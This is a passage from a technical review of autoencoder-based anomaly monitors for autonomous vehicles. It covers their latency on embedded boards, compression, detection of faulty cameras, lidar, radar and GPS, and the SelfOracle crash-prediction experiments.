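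Scoring a frame by its reconstruction requires running the decoder as well as the encoder. When Feng and colleagues rebuilt two earlier detectors on a workstation, the one that compared pixels took 12.7 milliseconds and 47 megabytes of memory, while the one that scored only the latent code took 7.2 milliseconds and 14 megabytes. Drawing several codes per frame, as Cai and Koutsoukos did, multiplies the computation.

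Moving data can take longer than running the network. The original road-obstacle detector sent the network's output from the graphics processor (GPU) to the main processor for scoring. De Martino and colleagues moved the scoring to the GPU and cut the time per frame from 235 to 62 milliseconds, with almost no change in accuracy. Compiling the whole program for the board gave most of the remaining speedup. Too little memory can also slow a monitor. Yuhas and colleagues found that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, could process more frames per second than a Jetson Nano with 2 gigabytes of memory, apparently because the Jetson kept moving data between memory and slower storage.

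Driving software may already use most of a car's processor. In *Trailblazer-F* (2026), two experimental driving models took an average of 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per run on a vehicle-mounted Orin. They still took 0.9 and 3.7 seconds after the paper's speed-up. A monitor that shares this processor has to wait or slow the driving model down. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that execution time roughly doubled once the number of running programs exceeded half the number of processor cores. The effect depends on model size, though. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), a small image classifier left so much of the GPU unused that several copies ran without interfering with each other.

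### Scoring motion without a decoder

In 2021, Feng, Ng and Easwaran designed a detector to run on small computers. They reasoned that a car's safety depends mostly on keeping clear space around it, so a monitor should look for unfamiliar motion and ignore unfamiliar scenery. Their detector uses optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between two frames. The estimate assumes that a small patch keeps its brightness $I$ as it moves, so the program looks for the displacement $v$ that satisfies

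$$I(x+v,\,t+1)=I(x,t).$$

Distant buildings barely move in the picture and mostly drop out, while a car cutting in produces a strong patch of motion.

Seven consecutive frames give six flow fields. One encoder compresses the horizontal motion to 12 numbers, and another does the same for the vertical motion. A shared decoder rebuilds the flow during training, but the monitor doesn't need it on the road because the anomaly score is the sum of the two codes' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the prior.

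Flow values in normal driving cluster tightly around zero, so Feng and colleagues also tried a prior much narrower than the standard normal distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes unstable with such a prior because it divides by the prior's variance. They replaced it with a squared Wasserstein distance, which for one number in the code is

$$(\mu_j-\mu_p)^2+(\sigma_j-\sigma_p)^2,$$

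where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the prior's mean and standard deviation. This stays finite however narrow the prior is.

Training used 27,519 simulated images from the Synthia data set and, separately, 1,870 real images from nuScenes. The simulated anomalies included a pedestrian or car suddenly appearing in the lane, a crash ahead and a rapidly shrinking gap to the next vehicle. Turns at intersections also counted as anomalies because the simulated training footage showed only straight driving, but a monitor in a real car would have to treat turns as normal. The real test images came from the first 48 frames of the same ten videos that supplied the training images, which probably made that test easier.

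The table gives each detector's precision at the threshold where it caught 95 percent of anomalies. All three were trained and tested on footage from the same data set.

| Anomaly | Pixel error | Latent code of a beta-VAE | Optical flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous motion, simulated | 0.397 | 0.413 | 0.483 |
| Rain, simulated | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| Rain added to simulated footage | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.969 |
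| Rain added to real footage | 0.653 | 0.504 | 0.713 |

Optical flow did best in every row of the table. Its AUROC was at least 0.98, but more than half of its alarms for dangerous motion were false. Using the Wasserstein distance and the narrower prior together raised the precision of these alarms to 0.826.

Optical flow fails when visibility is very poor, so the group added the entropy-corrected pixel score for darkness and fog. At the same detection rate, the correction raised precision from 0.542 to 0.706 for simulated darkness and from 0.634 to 0.788 for fog added to real footage, but lowered it from 0.540 to 0.531 for fog added to simulated footage.

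The motion detector had its greatest advantage when the group trained on simulated drives and tested on real ones, or the reverse. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.064, while the two earlier detectors were near or below chance in six of eight such tests.

### The detector on a Raspberry Pi

The full motion detector took about half a second per check on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The group reduced the detector's input from six flow fields to one and ran the encoders on a Google Edge TPU, a plug-in accelerator that calculates with 8-bit integers. They also converted the two earlier detectors for the Edge TPU.

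| Detector | Pi alone, 32-bit | Pi with Edge TPU, 8-bit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Optical flow, one field | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms |
| Latent code of a beta-VAE | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms |
| Pixel error | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms |

The motion detector's encoders ran more than four times faster, taking 26.6 milliseconds instead of 117.7. But the Pi still needed 31.7 milliseconds to calculate optical flow, so the whole check was only 2.6 times faster. The pixel-error detector became slower because the Edge TPU couldn't run most of the decoder's layers and had to send intermediate results back over a USB cable.

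The reduced version of the motion detector, which uses one flow field instead of six, takes an average of 58.3 milliseconds per check, so it could handle about 17 frames a second if the computer did nothing else. However, it was much less reliable than the six-field version, which produced the group's best results. In tests on simulated footage after training on real footage, going from six flow fields to one lowered precision from 0.792 to 0.372 for dangerous motion and from 1.000 to 0.411 for simulated rain.

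### Quantisation, pruning and skipped frames

Converting a network to 8-bit integers is a form of quantisation. It replaces each real number $r$ with one of 256 whole numbers,

$$q=\operatorname{round}(r/s)+z,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $z$ is the integer that stands for zero. One encoder in the Edge TPU version used a step of about 0.016 and a $z$ of 13, so 0.5 became 44. Differences much smaller than the step disappear.

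Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, compared ways of quantising a beta-VAE on a Jetson Nano. With step sizes fixed in advance, a check took 56 milliseconds on the main processor. Calculating some of the step sizes for each new input raised this to 90 milliseconds and made the time vary more. Both versions needed about a quarter of the original model's memory. A version trained to account for quantisation had a slightly higher AUROC than the original, which scored 0.852. However, the original was a weak benchmark, since it raised false alarms on a quarter of the normal images.

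Quantisation changes the reconstruction errors, so developers have to set the threshold again. Khandelwal and Shreejith did this using only normal data, and the threshold rose from 68 to 73 for one test car and from 49 to 52 for the other. For the attack that most resembled normal traffic, the detection rate in one of the cars fell from 96.8 to 94.2 percent.

How much lower precision speeds up a network depends on the hardware. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a fruit detector on a Jetson Orin Nano took about 12 milliseconds with 32-bit numbers and 6 with 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit integers were hardly faster. Lower precision can also make a network fail on one device but not another. When de Martino and colleagues first compiled their network in 16-bit precision, part of it produced almost meaningless values on the Orin, although the same code worked on a desktop graphics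 card. Developers therefore need to repeat their accuracy tests on the computer the car will use.

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. This saves storage, but ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros, so each anomaly check may take just as long. Bansal and colleagues found that the VAE's loss barely changed until they had pruned about 60 percent of the network. The AUROC, however, dropped sharply after about 50 percent, so a developer who watched only the loss would have pruned too much.

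Removing whole layers does save time. The group pruned half the weights, removed the layer with the most zeros, trained the smaller network and repeated this until accuracy fell too far. For the optical-flow detector, this and the other compression steps cut computing time by 20 percent on the GPU and 28 percent on the main processor, and kept the AUROC within 5 percent of its original value. They needed examples of anomalies to decide when to stop, so the result might not hold for other anomalies. Yuhas and colleagues found a similar problem when they shrank the input to colour images of 26 by 26 pixels. At that size, a beta-VAE detected changes in brightness with an AUROC of 0.823 but rain with only 0.5.

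Quantisation and layer removal reduce the computation in every check, including the slowest, but they don't remove the wait for a busy processor. Checking only every second frame halves the average load but doesn't shorten each check. It also doubles the time needed to collect evidence from a given number of frames. A skipped frame can also make the next check slower. On a workstation, the full motion detector took 7.6 milliseconds when it could reuse earlier flow fields. After a dropped frame, it had to calculate them all again, which took 26.3 milliseconds.

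### Average and worst-case times on recent hardware

The 13.3 milliseconds on the Jetson AGX Orin is an average over 2,000 runs in the board's highest power mode, excluding the time to load and normalise the image. It shows that a modern vehicle-class board can run a large detector quickly, but it does not show the longest delay. The detector also needs more work before its speed is of much use. Its average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, was 87 percent when the test counted only the road area and 0.2 percent when it counted the whole image.

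*Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports timing in more detail. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older board, its autoencoder took 5.0 milliseconds on average, less than 6.5 in 95 percent of runs and 8.9 at most. Train doors take several seconds to open or close, so even the slowest run was easily fast enough. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), by contrast, a small image network on the main processor of a Jetson Orin Nano took between about 80 and 250 milliseconds. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, its fastest runs would have finished about 20 milliseconds early and its slowest about 150 milliseconds late.

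Some of this variation comes from competition for memory. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the main processor and GPU on this board share memory, so a program can slow a network down even when the two run on different processors. The paper proposes accepting a device if 99 percent of its checks finish within 100 milliseconds. At ten checks a second, that rule would allow one late result every ten seconds on average. A car might tolerate isolated late results, but a burst during an emergency would be more dangerous.

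*DARIS* (2025) notes that reserving enough time for the slowest possible run often wastes capacity or relies on estimates that are far too pessimistic. Its scheduler instead gives urgent GPU tasks priority, which reduces missed deadlines but does not guarantee that every deadline is met.

An autoencoder on a separate chip competes less with other software for computing time. Khandelwal and Shreejith ran theirs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits developers can configure for one task. The autoencoder had its own circuits, so neither the car's control software nor a second attack detector on the same chip could delay its calculations. Each check used 1.1 millijoules of energy. In *Exploiting temporal parallelism for LSTM Autoencoder acceleration on FPGA*, Leftheriotis, Masouros and colleagues (2026) ran autoencoders for sensor sequences up to 79.6 times as fast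 as on conventional processors. Both projects used small inputs, and a camera image would need far more circuits and memory.

### Designing the monitor and the brakes together

If the monitor and the perception network share a processor, making one more accurate can make the other late. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, therefore designed both together. Their simulated car braked if an object detector detected a vehicle or pedestrian, or if a monitor flagged the image as unfamiliar. Both networks ran on the GPU of a Jetson Nano, which could process only one at a time. If a network missed its deadline, the system discarded its result, so a late result could not trigger the brakes.

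They measured risk as the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity. Failing to brake for an obstacle had a severity of 3, because it could cause a head-on collision, and braking without an obstacle had a severity of 1:

$$R=3\,P(\text{obstacle, no braking})+P(\text{no obstacle, braking}).$$

This measure combines accuracy and timing. The object detector missed obstacles in small images and finished too late on large ones. A search program varied the image sizes, the two thresholds and the type of monitor to find the lowest risk at an average processor load no higher than that of the object detector alone. Testing each design required training two networks, so the program used earlier results to choose the next design.

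| System | Deadline | Object detector's image | Monitor's image | Risk | Processor load |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object detector alone | 250 ms | 192 × 192 | none | 0.634 | 92.5% |
| With monitor | 250 ms | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 0.210 | 92.3% |
| With monitor | 333 ms | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 0.274 | 66.5% |

Adding the monitor reduced the risk by 67 percent at the 250-millisecond deadline according to these figures, although the paper's abstract gives 42.3 percent. The object detector had to use smaller images to make room for the monitor. The monitor always ran first, because otherwise the object detector would have occupied the GPU for nearly the whole period. A beta-VAE that scored only the latent code beat a reconstruction-based monitor in every experiment, because the reconstruction-based monitor often missed its deadline. The search found no workable design on this board for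 a 200-millisecond deadline. At 250 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres between frames.

Most of the remaining risk came from unnecessary braking. By this measure, a car that braked at every frame would have a risk equal to the share of frames without an obstacle, so the monitor's benefit depends heavily on how often obstacles appear in the test images. Yuhas and Easwaran also treated successive frames as independent and used artificial rain as the only anomaly. They acknowledge that the calculated risk is valid only if the test data contain the same mix of rare situations as the road.

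## Detecting faulty and degraded sensors

A monitor that processes images as fast as the camera captures them can still miss a broken sensor. Some faults make a single image or scan look abnormal, but others leave each reading plausible, and the monitor can detect them only by comparing several sensors.

### Faults in cameras, lidar and radar

Dirt, ice, condensation and cracked lenses degrade camera images, as do electronic faults such as dead pixels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also includes errors in the software that processes the raw image. A wrong white balance tints the whole image, and wrong correction values for a wide-angle lens distort the image's geometry. Faults can also combine, as when a crack lets in moisture and the condensation scatters the light further.

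A tint should raise the reconstruction error of a colour autoencoder, but a single dead pixel barely changes the error averaged over a frame. Poor focus may even lower the error, because an image without fine detail is closer to the autoencoder's blurry reconstruction.

Rain weakens lidar's reflected laser pulses and reduces the number of points in each scan, according to experiments reviewed by Zhao and colleagues. Fog shortens lidar's range. One experiment found a shorter range in turbulent snow, but another found no effect. A failed laser diode removes the points that it would have measured. An autoencoder trained on complete scans tends to fill such gaps, which raises its reconstruction error. But an open field also reflects few pulses, so a low point count alone doesn't prove that the lidar is faulty.

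Heavy rain can degrade even radar, since it may reflect enough of the signal to hide real objects. Signals from other transmitters can add clutter if the radar's software fails to filter them out, and this should raise the reconstruction error. Heat can also expand the antenna and shift the radar's calibration, so it places a real car slightly to one side. The radar data still look normal, as does a scan from a misaligned lidar. A monitor that scores each sensor separately will probably miss both faults. To catch them, it has to check whether two sensors place the same object in the same position.

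### Faults in position and motion sensors

Satellite signals reflect off tall buildings, which can cause errors of a few metres to tens of metres in the calculated position. The position can also jump, become noisy or disappear in a tunnel. A jump of 10 metres between readings a tenth of a second apart implies a speed of 360 km/h, so a simple check on maximum speed would catch it. The same check would miss a gradual shift of 10 centimetres per second, which looks like ordinary movement.

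A faulty wheel-speed sensor can stick at one value, drop to zero or read a few percent too high, so its reading may disagree with the speed from GPS. A wheel spinning on ice causes a similar mismatch, even though its sensor is measuring the wheel's speed correctly. An alarm is useful in both cases, but only the faulty sensor needs repair.

Inertial sensors often have a small offset that changes with temperature. An offset of 0.05 metres per second squared is hard to see in one acceleration reading. But if the offset stays constant for a minute and the car calculates its movement from these readings alone, the estimated speed will be wrong by 3 metres per second and the position by 90 metres.

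### How signals move together

Pressing the accelerator raises the engine speed, the wheel speeds and the GPS speed. After these signals are scaled to comparable ranges, a multi-sensor autoencoder compresses them together into one code. In the earlier example with two speed sensors, the code was the average of the two readings. In a larger network, it can represent acceleration, braking and turning. If the engine and GPS speeds rise while a wheel sensor reads zero, no code rebuilds all the signals well, so the reconstruction error rises.

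Some sensor readings are related across time, such as braking and the drop in speed that follows. Many monitors therefore process a window of several seconds instead of a single set of readings.

The error in each signal, or channel, gives a clue to which sensor is faulty. Channels differ in how accurately the network can rebuild them, so *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) divides each error by a limit from healthy data:

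$$d_k=\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\nu_k}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the reading in channel $k$, $x'_k$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $\nu_k$ is the level that 99.9 percent of that channel's errors stay below when the sensor is healthy. If $\nu_k$ is 2 degrees for steering angle and 0.1 metres per second for wheel speed, errors of 3 degrees and 0.5 metres per second give values of 1.5 and 5, and the larger value points to the wheel sensor. *Car Sensors Health Monitoring by Verification Based on Autoencoder and Random Forest* (2025) also checks car sensors against an autoencoder's estimates, with a threshold based on a normal distribution. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) picks out the signals with the largest errors and uses a table to find the part of the plant they belong to.

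However, the largest reconstruction error can point to the wrong sensor. Suppose signal A is normally three times as large as each of signals B and C, and a linear autoencoder compresses all three to one number. A fault then adds 11 to signal A.

| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True value | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading | 41 | 10 | 10 |
| Rebuilt value | 39 | 13 | 13 |
| Size of error | 2 | 3 | 3 |

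The faulty signal, A, has the smallest reconstruction error. Signal A has the most influence on the code, so its false reading changes the code and spoils the reconstruction of the two healthy signals. Engineers call this smearing.

*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes a remedy for linear models. For each signal, the program calculates how much the total squared error would fall if it replaced the reading with the value that minimizes that error. In the example, the total is 22. Replacing A's reading with 30 reduces it to 0, while the best replacement for B, 13.3, reduces it only to 12.1, so the fault must be in A. This method always finds the faulty sensor if a linear model fits the healthy data and only one sensor is faulty, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a deep autoencoder.

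Another approach is to discourage smearing during training. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) does this with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. Its method identified the faulty sensor in 83 percent of single-fault cases.

### Tests with injected faults

Most researchers test these monitors by adding artificial faults to recordings from healthy sensors. They therefore know exactly when each fault begins, but they also choose its size and shape.

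He, Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 40 signals from a real car, including wheel speeds, pedal position, GPS and inertial data (*Exploring Inherent Sensor Redundancy for Automotive Anomaly Detection*, 2020). The training data came from one normal 2.5-hour drive, sampled 20 times per second. They set the anomaly threshold at the average training error plus two standard deviations. To test the autoencoder, they replaced 25 of 10,000 normal sets of readings with anomalous ones.

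The versions trained with squared error and with squared logarithmic error caught all 25 anomalies, and nearly all the normal readings stayed below the threshold. A version trained with absolute error missed five. He and colleagues do not say how large the inserted anomalies were, so the perfect detection rate is hard to interpret. They also compared the autoencoder only with other versions of itself, not with a simple rule.

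An uphill stretch raised the error in all three versions because the training drive contained little uphill driving. In another test, anomalies of the same degree were easier to detect in vehicle speed and engine speed than in pedal position or acceleration. He and colleagues attribute this to stronger links between the speed signals and the other sensors. A sensor with few such links could fail without raising the total error much.

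Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas simulated faults in GPS, wheel-speed and lidar data from a Lincoln MKZ, then compared how well a temporal autoencoder, a clustering method and simple thresholds based on time and magnitude detected them. The thresholds worked best, catching most of the faults despite noise in the data. SwRI's project summary gives no detection rates or fault sizes. Large, sudden faults would favour a threshold, so the ranking might change with subtler ones.

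*STREAM-VAE* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2025), a study from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, examines subtler faults. The researchers inserted spikes, drifts, sudden shifts, flat lines, changes in variability and broken correlations into eight signals from test drives. The altered signals stayed within their valid ranges. About 9 percent of the 40,000 records were anomalous.

A VAE that represents fast and slow changes in one code may smooth out a spike or output a larger standard deviation, which reduces the penalty for a large error. STREAM-VAE therefore processes slow drifts and fast spikes along separate paths. Its AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.750 for a forecasting network and between 0.599 and 0.753 for six other VAEs. Its advantage over the best of these models is much smaller than the variation between training runs. In a separate comparison of design choices, the full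 STREAM-VAE reached only 0.664.

STREAM-VAE achieved an F1 score of 0.794, where F1 combines precision and detection rate into one figure between 0 and 1. Late alarms received full credit in this score because Özer and colleagues counted a whole anomaly as detected if any part of it set off an alarm. The model processes each window in 2.45 milliseconds on a laptop, so speed is not an obstacle to using it.

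*GRAD* (Jafari Naeimi, Norouzi and Abdi, 2025) replaces the autoencoder with a small recurrent network trained on labelled examples of normal and faulty GPS readings. Its inputs include the slope and spread of recent readings and their distance from a running average. The table gives F1 scores in percent for some of the injected faults. The Kalman filter in the first column predicts each reading from a model of the vehicle's motion and compares the prediction with the measurement. The convolutional network is another learned detector.

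| Injected GPS fault | Kalman filter | Convolutional network | GRAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error in one reading, smallest size | 48.5 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| Error in one reading, 4 times larger | 85.3 | 91.5 | 97.2 |
| Error in one reading, 400 times larger | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Drift up to 2 units over 20 readings | 86.7 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| Drift up to 4 units over 20 readings | 93.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 |

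The choice of method hardly matters for very large errors, but the learned detectors do better on small errors and drifts. The competing methods' scores appear to come from earlier papers, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same data. A fairer comparison is between GRAD with and without its network. On drone recordings from Zurich, its running-average rule alone scored 82 percent, and the full system scored 97.1 percent.

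On the road recordings, GRAD caught 98.35 percent of the faulty readings and wrongly flagged 0.89 percent of the normal ones. It was trained on faults that resemble those in the test, an advantage that an autoencoder trained only on normal data doesn't have. About a fifth of the test readings were faulty. If only one in 1,000 were faulty, the same rates would make about nine in ten alarms false.

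### Tests with real faults and real smoke

Tests on physical faults are rarer. In *Deep Convolutional Autoencoder for Assessment of Anomalies in Multi-stream Sensor Data* (2022), Geglio, Hedayati and colleagues, a team of Ford engineers and university researchers, trained a convolutional autoencoder on 271 drives from healthy hybrid vehicles. They also had 150 drives from vehicles with older batteries and a faulty battery connection. The autoencoder's inputs were 12.8-second windows of more than 50 powertrain signals.

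The autoencoder classified 97.4 percent of single windows correctly, and it classified every drive correctly when the error was averaged over the whole drive. Two standard outlier detectors reached 91.1 and 89.7 percent, and a fully connected autoencoder reached 60.6 percent. These three received only the average of each signal over a window, so they could not use changes within the window.

The fault was in the battery connection, and the sensors were presumably reporting it correctly. All the faulty drives also came from vehicles with older batteries, so the autoencoder may have detected battery age, at least in part. A test with old but properly connected batteries would separate the two explanations.

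*AutoDetect* (Robinson, Asef and colleagues, 2023) focuses on failures of the sensors themselves. It combines an autoencoder with clustering to check data that commercial vehicles in Britain sent to the cloud. It reports at least 90 percent accuracy, though that figure means little if failures are rare.

In the most detailed recent test of lidar degradation, *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) used a ground robot in a tunnel filled with artificial smoke, which weakened and scattered the laser pulses. Their autoencoder reconstructs 12 numbers describing each scan, rather than the scan itself. These include the point count, point density, the brightness of the reflections and the distance between the robot's lidar-based and radar-based position estimates. The autoencoder processes scans in windows of 100, or about 20 seconds.

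The researchers trained the network on clear air and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on healthy data. When the average error exceeded this threshold, the robot stopped using lidar to estimate its position and used radar instead. In one smoke run, it switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar stopped delivering scans. Without the six features that describe the number and density of points, it switched only 5 seconds before the scans stopped. The lidar-based position was eventually off by kilometres, while the system's output stayed within about 1.1 metres of the radar estimate on average. The output matched the radar estimate this closely largely because it was the radar estimate for most of the run. The researchers had no independent measurement of the robot's position.

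Neither of the two clear runs led to a lasting switch, but one followed the same route as the training data. The settings also suit a slow robot better than a car, because the system averages the error over the last 50 scans. That takes about 10 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time.

When scans stop arriving, the autoencoder's error stays at its last value. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore added a rule that switches to radar if the newest scan is over 1.5 seconds old. A car would need a shorter limit, since at 50 km/h it travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds.

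Physical models can also detect smoke without training on normal drives. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), another robot positioning system, uses the standard description of haze,

$$I=Jt+A(1-t),$$

where $I$ is the observed brightness, $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. In clear outdoor pictures, most small areas contain at least one pixel that is dark in some colour channel. Haze brightens these pixels, so the program can estimate $t$ from them and average it over the image. A low average indicates poor visibility even if an autoencoder could easily rebuild the grey picture.

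The same system checks whether a lidar scan contains enough information to calculate movement in every direction. In a long, straight corridor, the walls look the same after each metre, so the scan contains little information about forward movement even though the lidar works perfectly. An autoencoder trained in corridors would probably score that scan as normal.

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) drove with clear, broken and leaf-covered camera lenses and ran an object detector on the images. The detector's mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, was 0.65 with the clear lens, 0.54 with the broken one and 0.28 with the leaf-covered one. Each figure comes from only 50 to 60 samples, but the drop for the covered lens is large.

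Their camera monitor uses an image classifier rather than an autoencoder. They trained several classifiers on labelled examples of bad weather, blocked lenses and damaged image sensors, some of which they produced by physically causing the faults. The most accurate classifier reached 97.2 percent, but they preferred one with 96.7 percent because it worked better on unfamiliar datasets. Such a classifier can identify the type of fault, which helps determine whether the car should clean the lens or warn the driver. Wan and colleagues had also tried to produce gradual wear with repeated heating and cooling, but saw no significant loss of sharpness or calibration. Natural examples of slow camera failure may therefore be hard to collect.

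### When a simpler check works better

An autoencoder that scores one frame at a time cannot detect a frozen image that otherwise looks normal. If the camera stops sending frames, a timestamp check detects the failure immediately. A faulty computer might keep sending the old image with new timestamps, so the monitor should also compare pixels between frames or use a frame counter generated inside the image sensor. Electronic noise makes two real exposures differ slightly even in a parked car, so exact copies are suspicious unless the image is completely black or white. A checksum, a number calculated from the data to detect corruption, doesn't help because the old image is intact.

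**Slow drift.** A multi-sensor autoencoder can detect drift once the affected signal disagrees enough with the others, unless retraining or an adaptive threshold has adjusted to the disagreement. Some drifts are easier to measure directly. A car's rotation sensor should read almost zero when the car stands still, so the car can measure the offset at every red light. Zhao and colleagues describe a check that compares each wheel's speed with the average of all four. If three wheels read 20 metres per second and one reads 12, the average is 18, and the deviations are 2, 2, 2 and 6. A linear autoencoder that stores only the average does the same calculation. A larger network is worthwhile when the normal relation between wheel speeds is more complicated, as it is in bends.

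A small patch of dirt on a camera lens barely changes the whole-frame error, but it stays in the same place while the scenery moves. A monitor can average the error map over several minutes of driving, or look for areas whose pixels hardly change. It has to ignore the car's own bonnet, which also stays still in the picture. Supervised detectors are probably better where developers have labelled examples. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes SoilingNet, which recognises several types of dirt, and TiledSoilingNet, which locates dirt in more detail on small computers. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) identifies scarce data as the common obstacle for work on blocked lenses. Once the system detects a dirty lens, software can try to restore the picture, as in *REVIVE* (2026). If confidence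 in the restored image is low, that design calls for relying on other sensors, driving more cautiously or stopping.

The reconstruction error can fall as the picture darkens, so a direct brightness check detects dark frames more dependably. The monitor can compare the brightness with the camera's exposure setting, the time of day and the view from a neighbouring camera. If one camera goes dark at noon while the next one still shows a sunny street, the fault is probably in the camera, since a tunnel should darken both.

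An autoencoder may miss a fault that affects all sensors at once, such as the power failure in the earlier example, which sets every speed reading to zero. He and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an attacker cannot alter all the sensors. A check against physical limits can catch the moment of failure, because falling from 20 metres per second to zero within a tenth of a second would require a deceleration of 200 metres per second squared, about 20 times what tyres can achieve on a dry road. A voltage monitor would detect the power loss directly.

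If the shared error grows slowly, the car needs an external reference. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) uses the movements of the vehicle ahead, combining a Kalman filter with a classifier trained on normal data. The extra information improved detection, but detection worsened as the delay in receiving it increased.

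## Detecting unfamiliar scenes and predicting driving failures

Even when all its sensors work, a car can encounter a scene that its software handles badly. A monitor can be designed to detect unfamiliar scenes or to predict that the car is about to crash or leave the road. Predicting failures is harder because cars often drive through unfamiliar scenes without trouble and sometimes fail in familiar ones.

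### The SelfOracle experiment

Later studies most often use Stocco and Calzana's 2020 test of SelfOracle, the monitor described earlier, for comparison. They needed recordings of crashes, which the public driving data sets lacked, so they used a simulator from the online school Udacity.

The test used three neural networks that steer a car: Nvidia's DAVE-2, and Epoch and Chauffeur, which came from a Udacity competition. All three had learned by imitating a person's steering, and the group trained them to complete several sunny laps without a crash. Each network drove three simulated tracks (a lake, a jungle and a mountain road) in eight conditions, which makes 72 runs of two laps each. The conditions were the sunny weather from training, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-and-night cycle combined with each of rain, snow and fog. The rain, snow and fog varied between light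 and heavy on a 60-second cycle, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 drops per second. After a crash, the simulator put the car back on the track and the run continued.

The recordings contain 765 crashes and departures from the road, roughly one for every 75 seconds of driving in altered conditions. Stocco and Calzana cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each, and labelled a window anomalous if it ended 50 frames, just over four seconds, before a failure. SelfOracle had to raise its alarm within that window to leave a driver or a fallback the remaining four seconds to react. Stocco and Calzana left out the 60 frames after each failure, when the car was recovering.

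All other windows counted as normal, even in thick fog. The labels depended on what the car did next rather than on what the camera recorded, so an alarm in heavy snow counted as false if the car kept driving without a failure. SelfOracle processed the recordings after the drives, so its alarms did not affect the driving.

The table gives results for five versions of SelfOracle and for DeepRoad, an earlier method that Stocco and Calzana rebuilt for comparison. The 5 and 1 percent settings are the false-alarm rates they accepted for sunny driving when they set the thresholds.

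| Version | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% | Precision at 5% | Detection rate at 1% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77% | 28% | 56% | 32% |
| One hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% | 30% | 60% | 34% |
| Five fully connected layers | 0.911 | 56% | 30% | 11% | 24% |
| Sequence-based | 0.915 | 10% | 32% | 3% | 33% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 4% | 19% | 0% | no alarms |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 12% | 21% | 11% |

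At the 5 percent setting, the VAE caught 405 of 526 upcoming failures and raised 1,027 false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct depends on how often the cars crashed. About 6 percent of the counted windows came before a failure. If only one in 10,000 did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 1,500 false alarms for every correct one.

The convolutional version caught 19 failures at the 5 percent setting and none at the 1 percent setting. Its AUROC of 0.864 shows that its scores tended to rise before failures, so much of the problem lay in the threshold. This is even clearer for the sequence-based version, whose AUROC was almost as high as the VAE's but whose threshold was so strict that it raised almost no alarms. A method for setting thresholds that works for one autoencoder can therefore cause another to miss nearly every failure.

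In the preprint's introduction, Stocco and Calzana pair the 77 percent detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving. The false-alarm rate at that setting was 4.6 percent, and only the stricter setting brought it below 1 percent. The published version leaves out the incorrect sentence.

Hussain and colleagues later tested DeepGuard, a similar monitor, in the same simulator. Its best version predicted 93 percent of failures with Chauffeur, 83 percent with DAVE-2 and 80 percent with Epoch, compared with 81, 76 and 76 percent for SelfOracle's VAE in the original test. DeepGuard also responded to its alarms by slowing the car, braking hard or ending autonomous driving, which prevented 89 percent of the failures it had predicted. Many of the warnings therefore came early enough to help, at least at 30 mph on an empty track.

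### The claim of six seconds' warning

SelfOracle is best known for predicting failures up to six seconds ahead. To test this, Stocco and Calzana moved the anomalous window further and further back from the crash and measured how well the scores still separated it from normal windows. The separation was only slightly worse at 60 frames, or about six seconds. They found this surprising and advised caution, because the simulator changed the weather smoothly and the tracks always contained a fairly high level of anomaly.

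Six seconds is only a tenth of the 60-second weather cycle, so an image taken six seconds before a crash shows nearly the same fog as one taken at the crash. A simple fog detector might have achieved the same warning time. The result therefore reflects how long the bad weather had lasted more than how early an autoencoder can predict a particular crash. For example, an image taken six seconds before an impact cannot show a pedestrian stepping into the road four seconds later.

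### Predicting failures from the driving network's attention

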